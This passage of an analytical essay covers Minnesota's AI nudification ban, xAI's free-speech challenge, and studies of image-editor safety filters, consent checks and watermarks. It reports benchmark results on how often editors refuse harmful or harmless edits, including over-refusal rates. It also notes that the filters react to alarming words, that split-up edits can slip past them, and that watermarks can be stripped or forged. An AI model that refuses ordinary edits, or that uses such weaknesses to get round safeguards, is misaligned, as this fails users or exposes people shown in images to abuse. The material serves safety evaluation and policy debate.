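Lawmakers took the definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal sexual conduct law. Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". Including the inner thigh makes sense in a law about unwanted touching, but in a law about pictures it covers many images of people in swimwear. The ban therefore appears to cover the bikini edits that the EU's ban leaves out, including the first edits of Julie Yukari that strangers requested. It may also cover a picture of a man without a shirt.

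The law has no exception for consent. Masnick and Moody quote the legal expert Kathryn Tewson, who pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. So would a shop that lets customers try on swimwear virtually. The law would allow a surgeon to alter a clinical picture of a patient's bare chest, because the edit adds no body part that the original lacked, but not a clothed portrait.

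A company can also be liable without knowing what a user did. Suppose an editor handles 10 million edits of people in Minnesota and its filters miss only one prohibited picture per million edits. The maximum penalty would be

$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times \$500{,}000=\$5\text{ million}$$

A court could impose far less, but a cautious provider would have reason to refuse all swimwear edits or withdraw the feature from the state. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September court ruling.

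The only exemption is for tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial human skill and judgement in shaping the result. This should protect a program like Photoshop when someone uses it by hand. It probably doesn't protect an open-weight editor, because typing "remove the coat" doesn't take skill, even if installing the editor may. It is also unclear whether the maker still "controls" a copy on a stranger's computer.

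### The free-speech challenge

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The company relies on a doctrine called overbreadth. A court can strike down a whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. The doctrine matters here because xAI accepts that the state may act against non-consensual fakes. Its objection is to everything else that the law covers.

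Minnesota's highest court has given that objection some support. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), it upheld a state law against sharing intimate pictures without consent, partly because lawmakers had limited it carefully and exempted uses such as journalism. Masnick and Moody argue that the legislature already had a model and ignored nearly all of it.

Minnesota lawmakers have also proposed punishing users directly. *SF 5271* (2026), a bill posted the day after the governor signed the ban, would make it a crime to nudify someone's picture. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison and a $4,000 fine, according to track.mn, which summarises the state's bills.

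| | Sharing law upheld in 2020 | Tool ban of 2026 | SF 5271 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the picture | Whoever owns or controls the tool | The person who makes the fake |
| Lack of consent required | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intent required | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharing required | Yes | No | No |

SF 5271 would leave Tewson free to edit her own photograph and would put no duty on the maker of the software. It would still apply to someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private. A legislator could therefore accept that the harm begins when the picture is made and still not think the toolmaker should be liable.

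The Minnesota Attorney General's Office defends the state's ban in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what anybody says with it, and compares undressing software to lock picks. It also says xAI can't speak for users who want these pictures, because the company forbids such pictures and has sued some of those users.

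The state responds to concerns about satire by saying that the ban covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, which excludes parody by definition. That response works for a cartoonish picture of a politician as a muscular strongman, but less well for a photorealistic one whose joke depends on the setting. The realism test may also leave some victims unprotected. Viewers of Grok's public replies could see the request to undress the woman, so a defendant might argue that no reasonable person believed the picture was real. A court would have to decide whether to judge the picture alone or with the post around it.

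On consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This answers only part of the objection, because a customer who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her before buying it can't photograph herself in it. The state also suggests that people can still make lawful pictures by hand in a program like Photoshop, but that helps only those who know how to use it.

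Judges will examine Minnesota's ban more strictly if they see it as a rule about content rather than about a tool. For a content rule, the state has to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well, while for a tool rule it only has to show that the ban does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. xAI says that existing laws on deepfakes and removal are less restrictive. Minnesota replies that relying on them is like putting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. How well punishing users and removing pictures has worked in practice could therefore help decide whether the ban is constitutional.

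The federal government has partly supported xAI. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department told the court in August that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law.

### What the courts have decided

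Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. His main reasons for the second ruling were that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which suggested it didn't fear irreparable harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

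Frank did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The September ruling therefore did not endorse Minnesota's definition of intimate parts or its lack of a consent exception. Masnick and Moody call three months a perfectly ordinary time to prepare a challenge to a new law. In an earlier case about political deepfakes, the challenger waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

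Minnesota could enforce its ban for only two months before the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put it on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may think xAI is likely to win on free speech, but the order doesn't establish that.

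The appeal was still under review in early November. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, writes that the case may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. A ruling that companies must at least know about the misuse would bar Minnesota's approach but could still allow action against apps that advertise undressing, since their operators plainly know what they sell.

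### Removal duties and false notices

Free-speech critics also worry about laws that require platforms to remove pictures. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline took effect on May 19, 2026, and Florida and Utah also have removal rules, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. A person could send a false notice to get rid of a lawful picture, such as an adult performer's own work or an embarrassing news photograph. The platform would have two days to decide, usually without knowing the person who sent the notice or the person who posted the picture.

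Its incentives favour removal. Let $q$ be the platform's estimate of the chance that a notice is genuine, $F$ the cost of wrongly leaving a picture up and $L$ the cost of wrongly removing one. Removal is the cheaper choice when

$$qF>(1-q)L,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{L}{L+F}$$

If a regulator's penalty makes $F$ 99 times as large as $L$, the platform saves money by removing anything with more than a 1% chance of being genuine. The real costs are unknown, but $L$ is probably small, because the Act shields platforms from liability for removing pictures in good faith.

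Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate pictures, so it doesn't affect most political speech, and that the person complaining has to sign the notice. Wrongly removing a picture is also easier to correct than leaving up a fake, because a platform can restore a performer's picture next week but can't recall a fake nude that a whole school has saved. This is a strong argument for removing first and checking later, provided that the platform does check. A quick appeal would protect the performer without making victims wait. Heavy penalties for false notices are riskier, because they might frighten off victims who are unsure of the law.

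### How often the abuser is caught

The Take It Down Act already makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate fakes of someone without their consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Possessing child sexual abuse material carries up to 20 years. Britain has also criminalised non-consensual sexually explicit deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

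Enforcement is much harder to measure than the number of laws. xAI's complaint, as Minnesota's lawyers cite it, lists 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 244 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 205 suspended accounts. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one person can hold several accounts, arrests can come months after a suspension, and an arrest may not lead to a conviction. The figures concern the worst material, which police pursue hardest, so the rate for fakes of adults may well be lower.

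IBTimes UK reports that several British investigations into Grok pictures have stalled because police couldn't identify suspects, get information from X or pursue people overseas. The article gives no totals, but these obstacles follow from how such investigations work. Police usually start with an account name, and only the platform can link it to an email address or internet connection. A foreign platform may insist on a formal request through its own country's authorities. If the suspect is abroad, the police need another country's help to make an arrest.

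A company can't credibly argue that the law should target its users unless it helps the police find them, because it holds the evidence. Lieff Cabraser says the amended complaint in California accuses xAI of obstructing a police investigation into fakes of children made with Grok. The accusation remains unproven.

Police discover some cases by chance. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) describes a 23-year-old man in Washington State who had guns and drugs in his car when deputies arrested him in August 2025. They got a warrant for his phone, and one deputy recognised local young people in the pictures on it. Prosecutors allege that he used an undressing app on hundreds of photographs, some of children as young as 12. The case is pending, and he is presumed innocent.

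The crocodile prosecution faced none of these obstacles. The landscaper's employer knew who had sent the picture, and both the landscaper and the evidence on his phone were in Singapore. The court sentenced him 15 weeks after the hoax, and nobody had to restrict the editor he used. If an anonymous account abroad had posted the same picture, the reservoir might still have closed, but a trial would have been unlikely.

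More than half of victims of sexual fakes don't know who targeted them, according to testimony to Minnesota's legislature. Three women who did know told lawmakers that a man they had trusted used pictures of them and dozens of others to make fakes. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and helping to find the other women. A conviction might give her some justice, but it wouldn't give back the lost months or make her certain where the pictures are.

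Punishment is least suited to schoolchildren. Another of the women, Molly Kelly, pointed out that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a fake between lessons. A child that age is unlikely to consider the risk of prison first, and few people would want a court to send them there.

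## Can filters tell a harmful edit from an ordinary one?

Supporters of refusal and defenders of open tools disagree partly about whether a filter can reliably separate harmful edits from ordinary ones. With a reliable filter, a provider can prevent a great deal of harm with little effect on everyone else. Without one, it must either turn away many harmless users or let many abusers through, so a useful test has to count both kinds of mistake.

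EditSafetyBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, does count both. The researchers took 660 pictures from an existing collection, half safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 risk categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and politics. To avoid borderline cases, they scored the candidates with OpenAI's moderation tool and chose the safe pictures with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

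They then gave every picture the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three would make a picture safer, for example by blurring sensitive details. The other three had harmful wording, such as adding unsafe elements. Because the instructions never varied, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

### Words count for more than pictures

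The four systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini ("GPT" below), and the hosted and downloaded forms of one Qwen editor. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 200 everyday photographs unrelated to any risk category.

| Share of requests blocked | Harmful wording, any picture | Neutral edit, unsafe picture | Safer edit, unsafe picture | Harmless edit, everyday photograph |
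|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 20.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen, hosted | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Gemini and GPT blocked most requests with harmful wording but fewer than a quarter of neutrally worded requests to edit unsafe pictures. When the wording was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. GPT allowed 18.5% of harmful requests to edit safe pictures and 18.3% of those to edit unsafe ones. OpenAI's moderation tool, by contrast, gave a higher average risk score to an unsafe picture with a neutral request (0.195) than to a safe picture with a harmful request (0.113).

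Filters seem to check even the wording of an instruction only superficially. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although the moderation tool gave both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals.

The second and third columns are also surprisingly close. GPT blocked about a fifth of the requests to brighten, crop or sharpen an unsafe picture, and about the same share of requests to make it safer. When these systems do react to an unsafe picture, the type of edit requested seems to make little difference.

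### Sexual and political pictures

Sexual content was the main exception. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of requests involving safe sexual pictures but only 14.8% of those involving unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. Even the hosted Qwen editor, which blocked little else, blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures. For hate, GPT allowed slightly more requests involving unsafe pictures than safe ones.

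So a filter can take the picture into account if its developers have a good classifier. Undressing edits usually start from a clothed photograph, so a nudity classifier helps against them only if the provider also runs it on the edited image.

GPT allowed 70.4% of requests for unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. A third of the instructions had harmful wording, so a system that blocked only those would have allowed 66.7%. GPT's rate was close to that, so it evidently treated the pictures themselves as ordinary. Gemini must also have refused nearly half of the harmlessly worded instructions.

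That is the opposite of what one would expect from the companies' written rules, since OpenAI prohibits campaigning while Google prohibits only deceptive political content. The category covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so some of Gemini's refusals would probably have stopped a local newspaper from cropping a picture of a march.

### A million harmless edits and a thousand harmful ones

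In a mass product, the error rates in the table would add up to many mistakes. Of a million harmless edits to everyday photographs, Gemini would refuse 36,000 and GPT 7,000. Of a thousand requests with harmful wording, 129 would get past Gemini and 184 past GPT. OpenAI's tools make billions of pictures a week, so a 0.7% refusal rate would mean more than 20 million refusals a week.

This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the ones in the test. The figures for harmless edits come from 200 photographs and six instructions, or 1,200 requests per system. GPT's rate is therefore based on about eight refusals, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 13,000 per million. Harmless requests are also refused much more often when the photograph has a risky theme. On the safe pictures in the main test, which included harmless ones from categories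 such as violence, Gemini blocked about 11% of harmless requests and GPT 7%.

The figures for harmful requests come from the main test, where half the pictures were unsafe. On everyday photographs, GPT blocked only 68.5% of requests with harmful wording and Gemini blocked 88.8%, so they would let through 315 and 112 in every thousand. These rates are probably a better guide to how the filters handle undressing and news fakes, which usually start from an everyday photograph. But the harmful instructions were generic and none asked the editor to undress anyone, so the filters may block real undressing requests more or less often than this. Users who deliberately try to get around a filter would presumably succeed more often.

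How many refusals are justified depends on how common harmful requests are. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $h$ the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it blocks. The chance that a refused request was really harmful is

$$P=\frac{b\,h}{b\,h+(1-b)\,f}$$

If 3% of requests are harmful, which is about the share of intimate edits that Fontana and colleagues confirmed among Grok's public pictures, 78% of GPT's refusals and 43% of Gemini's would be justified. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, those shares fall to 10% and 2%. The Grok figure is based on requests that an unusually permissive tool carried out, so it is a poor estimate for other editors. Providers could work out $b$, the share of requests that are harmful, from their own records, but OpenAI and Google have not published it.

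### When the finished picture counts

Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned a picture but did not judge its content. An editor that accepts a harmful request may still produce a harmless picture. For example, a request to make unsafe content more prominent can have little effect on a photograph of a teapot, which contains nothing unsafe.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested AI image editors on scenarios that each paired a harmless picture with a harmless-sounding request, which together could produce a harmful image. Three AI models judged the edited images, and their average scores closely matched those of human raters. The edit was harmful in 29.0% of scenarios for GPT-5, 51.6% for Gemini 2.5 and 57.4% for Qwen-Image.

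Gemini blocked harmfully worded requests more often than GPT in EditSafetyBench, but here it did much worse. The two studies used different OpenAI models, so the rankings aren't strictly comparable. Still, a system that responds mainly to alarming words would probably miss more harmful requests when the wording is mild.

In *UniSAFE*, a weak editor can look safe because it fails to carry out the request. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), which tested combinations of two harmless ideas, may have the same problem. On its measure of how often the defences held, OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 scored 4.2% when a user described the combination in words and 26.9% when the user asked it to add one idea to a picture of the other. Two editors with open-weight versions, Qwen-Image and Step1X, scored slightly higher on the editing task. Since the downloaded Qwen editor refused nothing in EditSafetyBench,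 part of these scores may reflect failed edits.

The results of OpenAI's own tests look much better. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes 3,112 pictures made from prompts that the company had written to produce forbidden images. A grader found that 685 of them broke the rules. The check on the wording would have caught 77.2% of those, the check on the images 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 pictures. If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss $0.228\times0.127\approx2.9\%$. They actually both missed 3.9%, so they miss the same pictures somewhat more often than chance would predict, but a second check is clearly worth having.

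In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, the two checks caught only 87.5% of forbidden pictures. About 99% of attempts still ended safely in either mode, because the model made far fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode. These tests cover all kinds of image request and whatever OpenAI's policy forbids, so they don't show how often an edit of a stranger's photograph gets through.

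For Images 2.5, OpenAI added the check that Yang and colleagues recommend, which analyses the uploaded picture and the request together. Hostile prompts produced a forbidden picture 1.09% of the time with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI reports that neither version's difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The joint check may still work well on the edits it was meant for, because the test covered many other kinds of request and the model changed at the same time.

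Neither system card gives a rate of over-refusal, so the low figures are hard to interpret. A filter that refused every request would score perfectly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both measures. In an automated test, the filters alone avoided unsafe results 96.9% of the time and avoided over-refusal 89.9% of the time. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised the first figure by 0.6 percentage points, to 97.5%, and lowered the second by 6.9 points, to 83.0%. The test prompts probed the limits of the rules, so ordinary users would have met fewer refusals, but stopping the last few harmful pictures seems to mean wrongly refusing many more requests.

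### Guardrails that read the rules

A filter also has to apply the right rules, which depend on where it is used. The same picture may be acceptable in a medical app but forbidden in a school's. Most image filters learn one fixed set of categories. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to build one that checks whether a picture breaks a written policy supplied with it.

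To test this, researchers used Google's image editor to turn unsafe pictures into nearly identical safe ones, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Human annotators then labelled the pairs under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that forbade even a kiss. The share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest.

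The best version of their guardrail averaged 49.4 out of 100, barely above the 48.7 of the general model it started from. For four of the policies, the score was F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of flagged pictures that break the policy) and recall $r$ (the share of violations the guardrail flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Under the strictest policy, the best version scored 66, lower than the 74 a guardrail would get by flagging every picture (a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1). A model trained in the usual way on only the most permissive policy learned to call every picture safe, and scored zero under all the other policies.

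*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same brittleness with 265 images, each tested under an average of seven or eight policies. Training on matched pairs, in which one case passes and a very similar one fails, gave much better results. So progress looks possible, and a provider with its own moderation records could probably do better than either group.

Neither kind of guardrail, however, checks the user's request. It could check an upload or a finished picture, but it couldn't tell a request to blur a wound from a request to sharpen it. Yang and colleagues suggest combining a policy-reading guardrail with a separate judgement of what the user is trying to do. That should fix some of the mistakes in their table, since software can read both the wound in the picture and the word "blur" in the request.

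### Consent is not in the pixels

Suppose a man asks an AI image editor to put him in tiny swimming trunks for a joke birthday card. A colleague who wants to humiliate him uploads the same photograph and types the same words. A filter that looks only at the photograph and the words has to treat both requests alike. A more capable model would have the same problem, because neither input shows who is asking or why.

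If a share $q$ of such requests have the consent of the person shown, the filter's error rate on them is at least

$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

If 70 out of 100 requests have consent, a filter that allows every request makes 30 mistakes and one that refuses every request makes 70. The 30 mistakes are probably far more serious, so a provider may reasonably refuse them all, but that means refusing 70 people who did nothing wrong.

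The Grok data show that the wording of a request does little to distinguish a harmful edit from an ordinary one. Fontana and colleagues could not establish in any individual case whether the person shown had consented, even with the whole conversation and no time limit, whereas a filter has to decide in seconds.

Many of the edits were also mild individually. Three quarters of the confirmed cases combined two or more types of change, and a fifth altered the pose or viewing angle. A filter that checks each change separately may approve every step towards a picture it would have blocked if the user had asked for it all at once. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to check the whole conversation, including any reference pictures, before they publish the result. This would catch more sexualised edits, but it wouldn't show who had agreed to them.

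For full nudity, a provider can avoid having to tell harmful edits from ordinary ones by refusing them all, as OpenAI's rules do. Some adults lose a lawful use, but the decision no longer depends on a guess about consent. Swimwear is harder because shops, holidaymakers and people making jokes all have ordinary reasons to edit it.

### What identity checks would add

The missing information would have to come from outside the picture. A box for users to tick to confirm they have permission is easy to add but stops almost nobody. X could do better, because it records which account posted a photograph. If Grok refused to make revealing edits to pictures that somebody else had posted, it would block the typical request of January 2026, in which a stranger replied to a woman's post to ask for the edit. The stranger could still save her photograph and upload it as his own, but that would take an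 extra step and leave evidence on his account.

A stronger check would compare the face in the photograph with a live selfie from the user. This takes only one comparison, so the company wouldn't need a database of everyone's face. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the check wrongly rejects one genuine user in 50 and wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000. Of 100,000 people editing themselves, it would turn away 2,000. Of 100,000 attacks on strangers, it would let through 100, compared with 18,400 at the rate GPT let harmful wording through in the main test. Even a considerably less accurate check would distinguish the man with the birthday card from his colleague far better than a word filter.

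Real photographs would make the comparison harder. Faces may be small, turned away or partly hidden, and the law often gives no clear standard for a match. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) list identifiability among the open technical problems in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT. They write that existing guidance doesn't specify how similar a picture must be to a person. They also describe a study of AI-made faces in which software matched pictures that showed no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about other matches.

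The check would also require people to give biometric data to the maker of an image editor, which many would sensibly refuse to do. Someone with a good reason to edit another person's picture, such as a swimwear photographer, would need that person to confirm permission separately, and an abusive partner could force their victim to give it. A selfie can't prove that the user is an adult either. A provider could limit these problems by requiring the check only for revealing edits of real people, so most users would never encounter it.

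Knowing who owns a photograph does not help a filter detect other kinds of fake. The landscaper at Pandan Reservoir took the original photograph himself, and a customer who fakes mould on a box of strawberries owns both the strawberries and the picture.

### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would vary consent and keep everything else the same. Researchers could recruit adults who agree to have their photographs edited, then submit each photograph twice with the same request, once from the volunteer's own account and once from an unconnected account representing a stranger. They would run the test on the current ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok apps, with and without an identity check. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which account had been used for each picture. The same design would work for documents, with one account used to prepare a labelled training exercise and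 the other to prepare a false refund claim.

The test would also need far more harmless edits than EditSafetyBench had. To measure a refusal rate of 0.7% to within a tenth of a percentage point, researchers would need about 27,000, ideally a random sample of users' real requests. Only the providers have those requests, so they would have to take part and let outsiders check the scoring.

The law also makes testing difficult. Mai and colleagues report that the United States has no exemption for testing whether a system can produce abusive images, and that the exemption in England and Wales is not yet in operation. The volunteers' permission should remove most of the legal difficulty for pictures of adults, but it can't for pictures of children. Safeguards for children would need separate tests by an authorised body.

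The case for refusal would be very strong if a current editor blocked nearly all of the strangers' requests, allowed most of the volunteers' requests to edit photos of themselves, and refused well under 1% of everyday edits. If the editor treated both groups the same, a provider could still justify banning a whole type of edit, but would have to defend the ban to people who only wanted to edit photos of themselves.

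## Do marks survive, and do people act on them?

An AI image editor can mark every picture it makes without guessing who is asking or why, so marking avoids the consent problem that defeats filters. But for a mark to be useful, it has to survive whatever happens to the file, the platform has to read it and show a label, and the viewer has to take notice of the label. Researchers have mostly measured these steps one at a time, often using fully generated pictures rather than edited photographs.

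### Compression, cropping and screenshots

The signed record is easier to lose than the watermark. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and cropping or compressing a picture can break the signature. The record also often takes up more than 10 kilobytes, and many hosting services delete large blocks of metadata to save space, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026). This is the volume on pictures and video in the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). Fritz also criticises the C2PA standard for accepting signatures made with expired or revoked certificates, so a record that survives may still deserve little trust.

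Watermarks survive better because they are in the pixels. Fritz concludes that good ones survive resizing, ordinary cropping and re-encoding, but heavy compression or the loss of large parts of the picture may destroy them. Fritz's review of existing work, completed in October 2025, gives no detection rates of its own. It says the field has no common benchmark and almost no experience of attacks on watermarks in real use, which makes developers' claims hard to compare.

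### A second AI edit

Someone may put a picture that already carries a watermark through another AI editor. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-documented test of whether the watermark survives. The researchers marked photographs with eleven existing watermarks and two versions of their own, called VINE, then edited the photographs with AI and tried to read the marks. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table shows, for a selection of the watermarks, how often the detector still found the mark after editing.

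| Watermark | After InstructPix2Pix | After UltraEdit, whole picture | After UltraEdit, selected area only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE, robust version | 97.5% | 86.9% | 99.96% |
| StegaStamp | 93.7% | 51.2% | 98.8% |
| SepMark | 87.7% | 51.8% | 92.9% |
| MBRS | 83.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% |
| TrustMark | 77.7% | 43.5% | 76.6% |
| RivaGAN | 6.2% | 4.1% | 34.3% |
| DWTDCT | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |

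The last two columns show the same editing model used in two ways. When the user selected an area, the software left everything outside it unchanged, and detectors still found the MBRS mark almost every time. When the model could redraw the whole picture, they found it in only 7.5% of cases. Whole-picture editors often make small, unrequested changes to the background that a viewer may not notice but that can ruin a watermark.

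Lu and colleagues found that AI editors tend to keep a picture's broad shapes but redraw its texture, which erases any watermark pattern hidden there. Blurring has a similar effect and takes much less computation to simulate. When the researchers added blurred pictures to the training of a simple watermark, detection after whole-picture UltraEdit edits rose from 32.6% to 62.1%, evidently because the training had shifted the watermark to broader patterns.

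Broader patterns are also easier to see. Engineers measure the visible cost with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

RMSE measures the typical difference in colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, between the marked and unmarked copies. Fritz suggests that a PSNR above 30 is acceptable, which means a typical difference of no more than about 8. MBRS had a PSNR of 27.4, a difference of about 11, and StegaStamp just missed the limit at 29.7. The robust version of VINE reached 37.3, a difference of about 3.5. VINE did well on both counts, but its developers ran the test and had trained that version on InstructPix2Pix edits, so its result on UltraEdit is a fairer guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar editor.

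These editors are old, and the test did not include SynthID, the watermark that Google and OpenAI use. Later results are less encouraging. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) reports that even the most advanced watermarks could not survive having an AI model redraw the picture while keeping its content. VINE had survived more than 99% of such redrawing in the 2024 test, so the result probably depends a good deal on which watermarks researchers test and how heavily the model redraws. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) examines cases where a user only wants to edit the picture and removes the watermark by accident. Fritz doubts that any watermark can be completely robust against a model that rebuilds the whole picture.

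Losing the first mark matters less if the second editor adds its own. A picture edited in ChatGPT and then in Gemini should carry Google's watermark even if OpenAI's is gone, although people may no longer be able to use OpenAI's mark to find the original record. If the second editor is an open-weight model running without marking code, the picture can end up with two AI edits and no readable mark.

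Marks can also be forged, which can make a genuine photograph look AI-made. Fritz cites studies in which marks forged without access to the secret key fooled detectors, often several at once. Making a detector more tolerant of damage increases this risk, since it then accepts more pictures that only roughly match. People who want to check a picture themselves have few tools. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six and fooled five.

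### How many marked pictures get a label

Social networks remove many marks that survive other handling. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, on eight platforms. All eight deleted the credentials. Only YouTube added a note for viewers, who had to open the video's description to see it. The note read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

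That was a single video, but Indicator published a much larger audit the same month, for which it shared 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures made with their own tools.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only one of the five that had not improved. Labelling depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform.

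Meta's AI tool marks its pictures in a metadata field defined by IPTC, the news standards body. Instagram recognised some of those pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so some of the failures evidently occur because platforms don't read that field. This should be easy to fix, unlike the damage that AI editors do to watermarks.

In both audits, the auditors took files from large companies that say they mark their output and posted them as any user would, without trying to hide their origin. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, so platforms presumably label deceptive pictures less often. But both audits took place before the EU's marking duty began, and that duty may improve the marks even if platforms still don't have to show them.

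AI Forensics counted labels on posts that already appeared in search results. On TikTok, accounts that specialise in automated AI content had published more than 80% of the posts with AI pictures, and the platform had labelled about half of them. On Instagram, 3 of 13 posts (23%) had a label, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 50%. Both results fit reasonably well with Indicator's.

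### Belief, sharing and the pictures without a label

A label that reaches the viewer changes beliefs slightly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) showed Americans a social media post, with or without a label, containing a misleading AI picture that had really circulated. *Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) showed German Instagram users a mixture of AI pictures and real news photographs and asked whether each event had happened. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also varied whether the claim in the post was true, so that some AI pictures illustrated true stories and some real photographs illustrated false ones.

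| Experiment | Viewers | Effect of the label "AI-generated" | Effect on posts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 3,223 | Belief in the false claim fell by 0.14 standard deviations | Not tested |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 | Perceived authenticity fell by 0.27 standard deviations | Perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 | Viewers rejected 84.9% of false claims, against 82.1% without a label | Viewers believed more of the false claims shown with real photographs |

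A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.27 to about its 39th. So most people who would have believed the picture without a label still believe it with one.

Blunter wording may make labels more effective. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated". In their second, with 4,356 people, a label saying the picture was AI-generated and could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. Pawelczyk and colleagues, however, found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading". An automatic mark can support only the milder wording, because it shows only that AI was involved. Somebody has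 to check the facts before a platform can call a picture misleading.

The labels affected sharing less than belief. Averaged over all the labels, stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect. These results come from survey answers, and real users may behave differently when a picture is funny or makes their side look good.

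Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that viewers seemed to treat the label as a verdict on the story. They became less willing to believe true claims illustrated with a labelled AI picture, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with a real photograph. The researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones with a standard score,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

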